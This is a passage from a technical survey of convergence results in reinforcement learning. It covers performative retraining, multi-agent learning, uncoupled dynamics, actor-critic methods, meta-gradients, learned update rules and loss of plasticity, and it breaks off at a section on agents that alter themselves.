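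In delayed repeated retraining, the learner chooses a number k, keeps each policy for k rounds, and then retrains on the environment from the last of those rounds. If it retrains every round, the λ that guarantees convergence is of order S^(5/2)/((1 − ε)(1 − γ)⁴). Waiting multiplies this by ι, a number below 1 that measures how strongly the environment reacts to the policy within one round. Waiting also reduces the number of retrainings, though the total number of rounds may rise.

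These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and waiting longer between retrainings can prevent convergence. Suppose that in the two-road example λ is 0.05 and the rewards depend on a congestion level that moves halfway toward the current traffic share each round. After each retraining, the traffic share is twice as far from ½ as the congestion level was, on the other side. If the program retrains every round, the congestion level's distance from ½ is multiplied by ½ − ½ × 2 = −½ each time, so the program converges. If it retrains every three rounds, the factor is ⅛ − ⅞ × 2 = −1.625, and the traffic ends up swinging from one road to the other. The lag in the congestion level damps the program's overreactions, and waiting three rounds removes most of that lag.

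Rank and colleagues also proposed a method that uses data from all k rounds, with each round contributing v times as many samples as the one before. For k = 3 and v = 1.1, the rounds supply about 30, 33 and 37 per cent of the data, so the last round needs to supply only 37 per cent of the samples that ordinary delayed retraining would take from it. The theorem requires v to exceed 1/ε, so v = 1.1 suits environments that change slowly, with ε above 0.91. In 20 simulated runs on a version of the grid, the method settled faster than both alternatives. The experiment measured the distance from the average occupancy over the last ten rounds of the same run, which shows how soon a learner stops changing but not how much reward it earns.

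### Searching for the best policy

Retraining can miss the best policy because it treats each environment as given. To find that policy, a learner has to measure how the environment will respond. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) proposed an algorithm that does this through trial deployments. It shifts the current policy slightly in a random direction and slightly in the opposite one, then evaluates each version in the environment it produces. The difference between the two results shows whether moving in that direction improves performance once the environment has reacted. After averaging over many directions, the algorithm moves the policy a small fraction of the way toward one that, in each state, nearly always takes the action with the largest estimated gain.

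The regularised objective includes a bonus for randomness (entropy) with weight λ. If the environment responds smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and λ is large relative to the response, then a policy that no small change can improve is the best policy overall. With high probability, the algorithm then comes within ε of the best regularised value after on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many evaluations.

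In Chen and Huang's test, with 5 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, the reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it. Repeated retraining and Chen and Huang's algorithm both start from the uniform policy, which takes every action with probability ¼. Under that policy, every action gives a reward of ¼ and leads to the same distribution of next states, so no action is better than another, and the entropy bonus favours staying uniform. Repeated retraining never left the uniform policy, while Chen and Huang's algorithm reached much better ones. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state would receive a reward of 1 per step instead of ¼. Even with the entropy bonus, which has weight 0.5 here, the uniform policy has a value of 18.9, compared with about 20.6 for the best policy.

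The test shows how retraining can get stuck, but it does not illustrate the new theorem. The uniform policy is not optimal, yet small changes to it leave the value the same to first order, so the theorem's condition on λ cannot hold here. The algorithm still moved away from the uniform policy because its step depends only on which estimated gain is largest, however small the differences are. It also used 802,000 policy evaluations, which the program computed from a known model. Outside a simulation, each evaluation would require deploying a policy and waiting for the environment to respond.

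### Learners that chase each other

A learner's environment may also contain other learners. The standard model is a Markov game (also called a stochastic game), an MDP in which several agents act at once and their joint action determines the rewards and the next state. When all the other agents keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning converges. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

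Matching pennies is a game with a single state. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose that after each round both players switch to the best reply to the other's last choice:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 2 |
| 3 | tails | tails | 1 |
| 4 | tails | heads | 2 |
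| 5 | heads | heads | 1 |

The cycle repeats forever. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Over a cycle, each player shows heads half the time, but neither player's policy ever approaches the equilibrium.

Learners can also cycle without such abrupt switching. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) cites a game by Lloyd Shapley in which ordinary Q-learners oscillate persistently. It also cites results showing that two Q-learners that randomise smoothly converge in single-state games when the players' interests are directly opposed or identical. In general, though, each learner averages data from opponents whose behaviour has since changed, so its Q-table mixes several MDPs.

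### Freezing policies during exploration

Arslan and Yüksel address this problem by dividing time into long exploration phases. Each agent observes the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and does not need to know that other agents exist. It follows one baseline policy for the entire phase, but with a small probability it tries a random action instead. Because all agents do this, each faces a stationary MDP until the phase ends, and ordinary Q-learning can estimate its values.

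At the end of the phase, the agent lists the policies whose actions are all within a small tolerance of the best according to its table. If its baseline policy is on the list, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, it either keeps the policy anyway, with a fixed probability called inertia, or switches to a random policy from the list. Without inertia, agents that switch at the same time can cancel out each other's changes. For example, two agents that want to match but currently differ would both switch and still differ. With inertia of ½, there is a ½ chance that exactly one of them switches, which makes them match.

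The method works for weakly acyclic games. In these games, agents starting from any combination of deterministic policies can reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time, each to a best reply that is strictly better than its current policy. Games in which all agents receive the same reward are weakly acyclic, because such switches can only raise the shared value. The class excludes matching pennies, which has no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

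Three further conditions apply. The agents must be able to reach any state from any other by some sequence of joint actions, the step sizes must meet the classical condition in each phase, and the tolerance and the rate of random actions must be positive but small enough for the game in question. Arslan and Yüksel then prove that

- if all phases are long enough, the agents are at an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired in every late phase;
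- if the phase lengths grow to infinity, this probability approaches 1;
- if they grow fast enough, the policies converge almost surely to one equilibrium.

The proof compares the agents with players that compute exact best replies. These players never leave an equilibrium, and from any other point they have at least a fixed positive chance of reaching one within a certain number of phases, so they eventually reach one. The agents behave the same way except in phases where a table is badly wrong. If the phases have a fixed length, such errors recur and can move the agents away from an equilibrium. If the phases lengthen fast enough, the error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many errors occur.

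Arslan and Yüksel tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. The state records whether both cooperated in the last step, and it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of 1,000 policy updates at which the agents were at an equilibrium, averaged over all 16 starting points.

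| Steps per phase | Share at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% |

The game has two equilibria, both counted as successes in the table. In one, both agents always defect and earn nothing. In the other, they cooperate whenever the record shows cooperation, which happens half the time in the long run, so each earns 0.5 per step.

Frozen phases, delayed retraining and regularisation all slow or pause the learner so that its environment looks stationary for a while. Two-timescale algorithms do something similar inside a single learner. If the pause is long enough, the learner finds an accurate best reply to the present environment, but its successive best replies may not converge. In matching pennies, learners with frozen phases would find each best reply correctly and still cycle, only more slowly.

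### Limits on uncoupled learning

Some of the difficulty arises because learners don't know each other's payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. They studied smooth, deterministic processes in continuous time that depend only on current strategies, not past ones. They proved that no uncoupled process of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in all games, even if the games are limited to those with a single equilibrium.

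One of their proofs uses a game with three players in a circle. Each has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. The three cannot all succeed, so the game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, as *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) explains in restating the argument. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability ½.

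A slight change to player 3's payoffs can make one way of differing from player 1 pay more than the other. Player 3 then stays indifferent between its actions only if player 1 shifts its probability, say from 0.5 to 0.55. A convergent process must be at rest at the new equilibrium, (0.55, 0.5, 0.5), so player 1 does not move there. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule it does not move at (0.55, 0.5, 0.5) in the original game either, although its equilibrium probability in that game is 0.5. If player 1 alone moves away from the original equilibrium, its own rule therefore does not bring it back. The same holds for the other two players.

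The last step of the proof uses the matrix that describes how a small change in each player's strategy affects the speed at which each player's strategy moves. Its three diagonal entries, which describe each player's reaction to a change in its own strategy, are all zero. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so their real parts also sum to zero. These real parts are the growth rates of small deviations from the equilibrium. The equilibrium can attract nearby strategies in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense only if all the growth rates are negative, which is impossible because they sum to zero.

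The theorem still allows uncoupled processes to converge in some classes of games, or to weaker solutions. They converge in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because each player can infer the other's payoffs from its own. In general games, they can reach correlated equilibria, a weaker solution in which players may coordinate through shared signals. Arslan and Yüksel's agents are also uncoupled, but their theorem is consistent with the impossibility result because it applies to weakly acyclic games, which exclude the three-player circle.

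Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can reach a deterministic equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. Under one such rule, a player repeats an action if everyone's choices were the same in both periods and the action was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. Once the players play an equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it. According to *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013), recalling only one period is not enough to guarantee this for every game. For equilibria that require randomising, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that extra internal variables allow a suitable process to converge from nearby starting points, but no single process works for every game.

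Such a search is slow because the number of joint actions doubles with each additional two-action player, reaching 1,024 with ten players. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in games with n players and two actions per player, any uncoupled process needs a number of rounds exponential in n in the worst case, even to get within some fixed distance of equilibrium.

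Sharing all payoffs would remove the informational obstacle, but others would remain. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) contains an impossibility result that also applies to coupled processes. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this result relies on a game with exact ties in its payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such ties, one convergent process is to pick an equilibrium and move straight toward it. However, computing even one step of this process is as hard as finding the equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any process that always converges, and whose individual steps are quick to compute, would imply such a method, even if the process took exponentially many steps.

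### Games in which independent learners converge

Recent work on Markov games therefore focuses on classes of games whose structure helps learners converge. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) lists results from 2020 and 2021 showing that independent learners converge in two-player zero-sum games, the class that contains matching pennies. In the 2020 result, by Daskalakis and colleagues, one player learns much more slowly than the other, so the faster one faces a nearly stationary opponent. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) concerns a stronger guarantee, that the players' current policies approach equilibrium, not just their averages over time.

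Markov potential games are another such class. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's own value. Every improvement raises the potential, so a sequence of improvements cannot return to its starting point. Chen and Huang report that Sahitaj and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 to games whose environment also reacts to the deployed policies, and that the agents in these games reach a performatively stable equilibrium.

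Few real games have an exact potential, so some recent work studies α-potential games, in which an agent that changes its policy can change its own value and the potential by amounts that differ by up to α. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) bounds the Nash regret of agents that learn independently in these games, including in one unbroken run. Nash regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the most that any agent could have gained by changing only its own policy. When it is low, the agents are close to equilibrium in most rounds, though they need not settle on one.

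How close they can get depends on α. An improvement larger than α still raises the potential, so any cycle of improvements must include one of at most α. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, each switch in the cycle gains 2, and the potential must return to its starting value after four switches, so α must be at least 2. No player can gain more than 2 by switching, so the potential doesn't rule out any cycle.

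## Update rules that change under a fixed outer rule

The results so far concern learners that keep the same update rule while the environment changes, but update rules often change too. Many programs explore less as they improve, some adjust their discount factor during training, and researchers have used one learning program to design the update rule of another. In each case, a fixed outer rule determines how the update rule changes. Convergence depends on the outer rule as well, because switching between update rules can prevent convergence even if each would converge on its own.

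### Two safe rules that fail in alternation

Suppose a learner's error has two parts, x and y, and the learner has two update rules. Each multiplies the error by a matrix, and one matrix is the transpose of the other:

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y)

B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]] turns (x, y) into (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y)

Repeating either rule shrinks every error to zero. Alternating them does not.

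| Step | A every time | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | (1, 4.25) |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.13) | (9, 2.13) |
| 4 | (1, 0.06) | (4.5, 19.06) |

From then on, alternating the rules multiplies the error by about 4.49, the larger eigenvalue of BA, every two steps. Rule A turns a small y into a large x. The increase is temporary if A comes next, since A halves x and has little y left to add to it. But if B comes next, it turns the large x into an even larger y.

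Both matrices are contractions, but in different norms. A shrinks the larger of |x| and 8|y| by at least a quarter at every step, and B does the same for the larger of 8|x| and |y|. In A's norm, a single step of B can make the error 16.5 times as large. The error grows without limit even though both rules have the same fixed point. The two maps by Csáji and Monostori that pushed an estimate outward shared a norm but had different fixed points, and the estimate's swings stayed bounded.

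Updates that switch between rules still converge if every rule shrinks the same measure of error by at least a fixed factor, and the rules can then come in any order. This measure can be a norm or, more generally, a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system runs. Changing the step size meets this condition because, if an operator contracts by a factor of γ, moving a fraction α of the way toward its output contracts by a factor of 1 − α(1 − γ) in the same norm, for any α between 0 and 1.

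With noisy updates, proofs of convergence speed usually need a smooth Lyapunov function, but the maximum norm has corners where the largest error switches from one entry to another. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) describes a general way to round off these corners while keeping the function close to the original norm. In the resulting bounds, a constant step size again leaves an error that never disappears. With step sizes α/(k + h) at step k, the bound on the mean squared error falls to zero at a rate that depends on α. If the Lyapunov function shrinks at each step by a fraction equal to 0.1 times the step size, α = 20 gives a bound of order 1/k. With α = 1, the bound falls only like k^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many steps.

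### Actors and critics

An actor-critic algorithm has two parts that change each other's task. The critic estimates the value function of the current policy, and the actor adjusts the policy according to the critic's estimates. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, the algorithm computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and makes two updates:

critic: V(s) ← V(s) + αₙ δ

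actor: θ ← θ + βₙ δ ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ contains the parameters of the policy π, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the probability of action a in state s. Suppose the critic's value estimates are 1.5 for the clean pump and 0.6 for the clogged pump, with γ = ½. If the agent washes the clogged pump, δ is 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15, so the actor makes washing more likely. If the agent runs it instead, δ is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the actor makes running less likely.

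The critic's target moves whenever the policy does, and the actor may move in the wrong direction if the critic is out of date. A two-timescale algorithm deals with this by making the actor's step sizes negligible beside the critic's in the long run:

βₙ/αₙ → 0.

For example, the critic step size αₙ = n^(−0.6) and the actor step size βₙ = 1/n both satisfy the classical condition. The critic's step size is 100 times the actor's at step 100,000 and 10,000 times at step 10 billion. Around step 10 billion, while the actor's step sizes add up to 0.01 and the policy barely moves, the critic's add up to 100. An estimate that moves toward a fixed target by those fractions keeps only about e^(−100) of its initial error. By then, the critic has practically finished evaluating the current policy before the policy changes much, apart from noise that fades as the step sizes shrink.

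The algorithm can therefore be analysed as two differential equations. The fast one describes the critic with the policy held fixed, and the slow one describes the actor with the critic at its equilibrium for the current policy. If each equation has a single equilibrium that attracts every starting point, the algorithm converges to the actor's equilibrium and the critic's equilibrium for that policy, given suitable conditions on the noise and the size of the parameters. Vivek Borkar proved a theorem of this kind in 1997. His theorem assumed that the noise at each step is independent of the past and that the parameters stay bounded, according to *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

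A small example shows why the ratio matters. Let x be a critic's estimate and y an actor's parameter, with updates

x ← x + α(3y − x)

y ← y + β(2y − x).

If x has settled at 3y, the second update changes y by −βy, and y shrinks to zero. But if the step sizes α and β are small and equal, x and y spiral outward, because y grows while x lags behind. The pair converges to zero only if β is less than half of α. If β/α goes to zero, it eventually falls below any such threshold, so the designer doesn't have to know the threshold in advance.

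Mahadevan and colleagues removed both of Borkar's assumptions. In reinforcement learning the data usually come from a single run, so each observation depends on the one before. Their theorem allows this kind of noise if it comes from a Markov chain with a single stationary distribution, and it proves that the parameters stay bounded instead of assuming it. The proof's new step bounds the fast parameters by the largest value the slow ones have reached so far. Earlier proofs compared the two at the same iteration, which does not work with Markov noise.

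They used the theorem to give the first proof of almost sure convergence for TDC(λ), a method that evaluates one policy from data gathered by another, using linear function approximation. Combining these with bootstrapping is known as the deadly triad and can cause divergence. TDC(λ) prevents this by learning a second set of weights that corrects the main update. The theorem does not directly cover an actor that gathers its own data, because the Markov chain would then change with the policy.

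### Actor-critic without a widening gap

In the example with x and y, a constant ratio below ½ was enough. Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, proved a similar result for table-based actor-critic algorithms. The actor and the critic update at every step with step sizes of the same order, and the actor's step size divided by the critic's only has to stay below a constant that depends on the environment and on how the agent collects data.

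The agent collects all its data with a fixed behaviour policy that gives every action a positive probability. At each step the actor moves its own policy a small fraction of the way toward one that favours the actions with the highest estimates. The critic uses the data to evaluate the actor's changing policy. The only condition on the environment is that some policy can reach every state from every other, which again excludes a pump that can burn out.

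Hamza and Chen found what the two matrices lacked, a single weighted Euclidean norm in which the critic's expected update contracts for every policy the actor might adopt. The contraction can be weak. If γ = 0.9, the rarest state takes up a tenth of the run, and the least likely action has probability 0.1, the guaranteed contraction factor is 0.9995. They then add the squared errors of the actor and the critic. Each error increases the other, but if the actor changes slowly enough, each adds less to the other than the other loses through its own contraction. The sum therefore shrinks until the only error left comes from noise and deliberate randomness in the policy.

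With suitably shrinking step sizes, the expected error of the final policy falls below ε after a number of samples proportional to log(1/ε)/ε². Halving the error takes a little more than four times as many samples, compared with about 64 times under an earlier bound for a two-timescale version. But in the better of the two variants, the bound also grows like 1/(1 − γ)^14, so moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10^14. For the pump, with a behaviour policy that chooses actions by coin toss, the factors multiplying log(1/ε)/ε² come to about 245 million, not counting an unspecified constant. Hamza and Chen expect that better techniques could reduce this dependence.

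These results bound an average over possible runs. Panda and Bhatnagar (2026), in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, instead bound the probability that a single run ever leaves a region around the best parameters after some step n₀. They study an agent that maximises its average reward per step and does gather data with its changing policy. Once early errors have faded, the radius of the region in their bound is proportional to n₀^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the radius requires an n₀ about 16 times as large.

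That rate omits two terms in the theorem it is derived from. One comes from the critic's approximation error and the other from how quickly the states mix. Neither shrinks as n₀ grows, so the theorem gives a neighbourhood of fixed size. The theorem also requires the average reward to be strongly concave in the policy's parameters, meaning that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This assumption fails for the common softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. Adding the same number to all the parameters of one state leaves the policy unchanged, so the average reward is flat in that direction.

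### Exploration that follows the table

A Q-learner that explores less as it learns also changes its update rule, because its policy determines which entries it updates. Here the switching is harmless in principle. Suppose the agent follows some exploration policy for a long time, and let d(s, a) be the share of steps at which it takes action a in state s. On average, one step moves each entry toward its Bellman target by a fraction α·d(s, a). For every policy that visits all pairs, the fixed point of this averaged update is Q\*. With α = 1, the update contracts in the maximum norm by

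1 − (1 − γ) × (the smallest d(s, a)).

All policies share the same norm and fixed point, unlike the matrices or the two maps, and only the contraction factor varies. If the pump agent chooses each action by a coin toss, the rarest state-action pair accounts for a sixth of the steps and the factor is 0.917. If it follows the optimal policy but takes the other action with probability 0.01, the factor is 0.998.

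Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, derived a convergence rate for an agent that takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise favours actions with high estimates. They assume only that some policy can reach every state from every other, whether or not the agent ever uses it, whereas the earlier rate that Liu, Xie and Zhang proved for linear Q-learning required every policy to visit all states reliably. As the target accuracy tightens, the number of samples needed grows at the same rate as with a fixed exploration policy, but the guarantee can weaken sharply as ε shrinks. If connecting the environment's states takes ten steps, in the sense of their proof, halving ε makes the guaranteed contraction about a thousand times weaker.

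Less exploration improves the agent's own behaviour once the table is accurate. In their bound on the squared loss in value of the policy in use, random actions contribute 12ε²/(1 − γ)⁴. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 this is 1,200, equivalent to a loss of about 35, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 20 for rewards between −1 and 1. Reducing that loss to less than 1 requires ε below about 0.003, which slows learning.

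Regret bounds measure both effects at once. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) gave the first such bound for ordinary Q-learning, without bonuses for rarely tried actions, in discounted problems in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. They first study Boltzmann exploration, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λₙ). The temperature λₙ falls like 1/(b log n), and a larger b makes the agent greedy sooner. The regret at each step is 1 − γ times the difference between the optimal value of the current state and the value the learner obtains from then on.

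Let R be the largest reward and let the gap be the smallest difference in any state between the value of the best action and that of a worse one. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after N steps is at most of order

N^(½ + 4a)/(1 − γ)^3.5 + N^(1 − b·gap/2), where a = bR/(1 − γ).

The first term comes from errors in the table and grows with b, because a greedier agent explores less. The second comes from bad actions the agent takes even with a good table, and it shrinks with b. For the pump, the gap is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the best compromise is b ≈ 0.062, which makes both terms grow like N^0.994. Under this bound, halving the average loss per step takes a run about 6 × 10⁴⁸ times as long, because the agent becomes greedy very slowly. Even with a perfect table, the odds of running a clogged pump instead of washing it are n^(−b·gap), so after a million steps the agent still runs it 46 per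 cent of the time.

A larger gap lowers the exponent, but never below 17/18, or about 0.94. Some of this difficulty comes from Boltzmann exploration itself. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) shows that with two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, the inverse temperature has to grow at least like (log t)/Δ, even if the learner knows both averages. But on some problems, keeping the inverse temperature above 2 log t from the start leads to regret proportional to the length of the run, because the agent can abandon the better arm after a few unlucky rewards. For Δ = 0.1, the inverse temperature has to grow at least like 10 log t, well above the level at which this failure can occur.

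Singh and colleagues avoid the dependence on the gap by adding uniformly random actions, with a probability that falls slightly more slowly than n^(−0.1). The regret then grows at a rate arbitrarily close to N^0.9. After a million steps, the agent still takes a random action about a quarter of the time. Methods that favour uncertain actions achieve regret that grows as √N. Ignoring constants, √N is 1,000 for a million steps, while N^0.9 is about 250,000.

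### Adjusting the update rule by gradient

In the examples so far, the designer chose the schedule in advance. A meta-gradient method adjusts the update rule according to how well it works. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write the learner's update as

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η),

where θ contains the learner's parameters, τ is recent experience, and η contains meta-parameters such as the discount factor. The method then measures the performance J′ of the new parameters θ′ on later experience τ′. By the chain rule, the effect of η on that performance is

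∂J′/∂η = (∂J′/∂θ′)(dθ′/dη).

The outer rule moves η a small step in the direction that improves J′. Computing dθ′/dη exactly would require tracing the effect of η through all earlier updates, so Xu and colleagues approximate it with either a decaying sum of past effects or the effect on the latest update alone.

Suppose the learner's estimate for a state is 1, the reward is 1, and the next state's estimate is 2. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor η = 0.5, the target is 2 and the estimate rises to 1.1. A slightly larger η would have raised the new estimate by 0.2 times the increase in η. If later experience from the same state gives a return of 3, the squared error is 1.9² = 3.61, and its derivative with respect to η is −2 × 1.9 × 0.2 = −0.76. A gradient step with an outer step size of 0.1 then raises η to 0.576.

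The return of 3 in this example is computed with a fixed reference discount factor, η′. Without a fixed reference, the outer rule could reduce the error by making the target easier to predict, for example by setting η = 0 so that the learner only has to predict the next reward. An agent that could also edit η′ would no longer have a fixed reference, so that case belongs in the sections on self-modification.

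Changing η also changes the learner's target. Because values are very sensitive to the discount factor, a value function that was accurate before the change can be badly wrong after it. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the value function and the policy η as an extra input, which lets the network learn values for different discount factors. The method achieved the best results at the time on 57 Atari games, but strong performance does not guarantee that θ and η converge together.

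### Errors in the meta-gradient

Even the direction of the outer update can be systematically wrong. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) identified two sources of this bias in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. One arises because the learner's updates are noisy and the outer objective is nonlinear. For example, if a parameter should be 1 after an update but is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is correct, while the average of its square is 1.25 instead of 1. Averaging over more outer samples does not remove this error.

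For K learner updates per outer update, their bound on this bias is proportional to

((1 + αc)^K − 1)/√m,

where α is the learner's step size, m is the number of sample runs per update, and c measures how quickly the learner's gradient changes with its parameters. With αc = 0.1, going from one update to ten makes the bound 16 times as large. Quadrupling m halves it. (The paper's summary gives the dependence as Kα^K, which would make the bias shrink with more updates when α is small and contradicts the lemma.)

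The other bias affects second derivatives, which the outer rule needs if it looks more than one learner update ahead. Standard automatic differentiation software gets these derivatives wrong because it doesn't account for how changing the policy also changes the data. The resulting error can grow exponentially with K. Tuning a discount factor over a single update avoids the problem because the formula then contains no such derivative.

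Both biases visibly affected experimental results. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a method that accounts for its opponent's next update failed with 128 samples per estimate of that update and succeeded with 1,024. On Atari games, a learner using a meta-gradient computed over the next three updates sometimes did worse than the same learner without one, and correcting the second derivatives improved the meta-gradient learner's performance substantially.

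### When a learned rule provably converges

Flennerhag, Zahavy and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Meta-Gradients*, proved convergence rates for a simplified setting. The learner minimises one fixed function f(x), and the outer rule adjusts the parameters w of its update rule. The proof requires that

- f is convex, which rules out local minima that are not global, and its gradient changes smoothly;
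- the update depends on w only through a linear term plus a constant, though it may depend on x in any way;
- the size of the gradient with respect to w stays within a constant factor of the size of the gradient of f.

The average of the learner's estimates then approaches the minimum at a rate of λC/T after T steps. C depends on f and on the range of w, and λ measures how strongly the update rule transforms the gradient. A good update rule can have a small λ, which improves the constant but not the dependence on T. A faster rate requires optimism, which here means that the outer rule also uses a prediction of the next gradient. The rate is then 4λ′C/(T² − 1), where λ′ is a constant similar to λ. If λC and λ′C are both 1, reaching an accuracy of 0.0001 takes 10,000 steps without optimism and 201 with it.

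The proof works because convexity turns the choice of w into an online learning problem with a known regret bound. Flennerhag and colleagues explain that it does not extend to other problems because the outer rule can reach a local minimum where no small change to w improves the updates, even though the updates are still not good enough to reach the solution.

Reinforcement learning usually violates the assumptions. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly in two successive states, which it does with probabilities p and q. Its expected reward, pq, is 0 when both probabilities are 0, 1 when both are 1, and ¼ when both are ½. For a maximisation problem, the convexity condition would require at least ½ at that midpoint. The condition on w is restrictive too. Tuning a separate step size for each parameter satisfies it, but tuning a discount factor generally doesn't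 if the return covers several steps, because the return then contains powers of the discount factor.

Another line of work keeps the update rule fixed and learns only where it starts. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation*, Xu and Zhu (2024) study an outer rule that finds one starting policy for a population of tasks. On a new task, the agent collects data once with that policy and then improves it in several optimisation steps on the same data. They bound the expected difference between the adapted policy and the best policy for each task. Earlier analyses usually compared the adapted policy with the best common starting policy, which can be a weak standard. If half the tasks reward turning left and half reward turning right, even the best common start may leave the agent far from optimal after one round of data. Their bound therefore includes a measure of how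 much the tasks' optimal policies differ.

### Update rules discovered by machine

Newer methods search a much larger space of update rules. One example is DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues presented in *Nature* in December 2025. In DiscoRL, a neural network computes the targets for the learner's updates instead of a human-written formula, and an outer procedure trains that network on learners' experience. The released rule, Disco103, can match or surpass human-designed rules on the game benchmarks Atari, Procgen and Crafter, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026).

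Once the search is over, Disco103 is again a fixed update rule, and the classical question is whether repeated updates contract toward a good answer. Benchmark scores cannot establish this. A proof would need a norm or Lyapunov function that covers both the learner's parameters and the internal state the network carries from one update to the next. Without such a proof, the evidence for the rule is limited to the environments in which people have tried it, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that learned algorithms often transfer poorly.

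Discovered update rules are even harder to transfer when other agents are also learning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* treats as an open question how a rule discovered in stationary, single-agent environments performs alongside a teammate that is also adapting. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) searches for rules directly in games where a learner tries to influence how its opponents learn.

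Language models can also write update rules as programs. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the search covers every executable rule of a certain form whose updates keep the policy's parameters within their permitted range, while the network architecture, optimiser and training loop stay fixed. These requirements ensure that the program runs, but they do not guarantee contraction. If the parameters may take any value, a rule that doubled them at every step would meet the requirements, and only its poor performance would count against it.

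### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A learner's response to updates can change during training even if its update rule does not. In a neural network, the effect of an update depends on the weights that earlier training has produced. In a table, by contrast, an update with α = 0.1 always moves an entry a tenth of the way toward its target.

A common type of unit in neural networks outputs max(0, wu + c) for an input u between 0 and 1. With w = 1 and c = 0, the output is positive for every positive input. If a large update pushes c to −2, the output is 0 for every input, and small changes to w or c leave it at 0. The gradient is then zero, so further training on inputs in this range never changes w or c, even if a later task requires a different output. If many units fail in this way, the network can no longer fit new targets, although its update rule and step size are the same as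 at the start of training.

Silent units are one cause of loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained with standard deep learning methods on long sequences of image classification tasks eventually learned no better than a shallow network. They found the same problem in reinforcement learning, including with a simulated robot walking on ground whose friction changed from time to time. Smaller step sizes would not revive a unit whose gradient is zero. The remedy that worked in their experiments was continual backpropagation, an outer rule that keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random weights.

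## Actions that alter the agent: what Q-learning and Sarsa converge to

Changes to a learner can come from its designer, an outer rule or training, but also from its own actions. For example, a robot that damages a motor may no longer be able to carry out some movements. This is the simplest setting in which an agent affects itself, and convergence can still be proved in it.

### Whisky and gold

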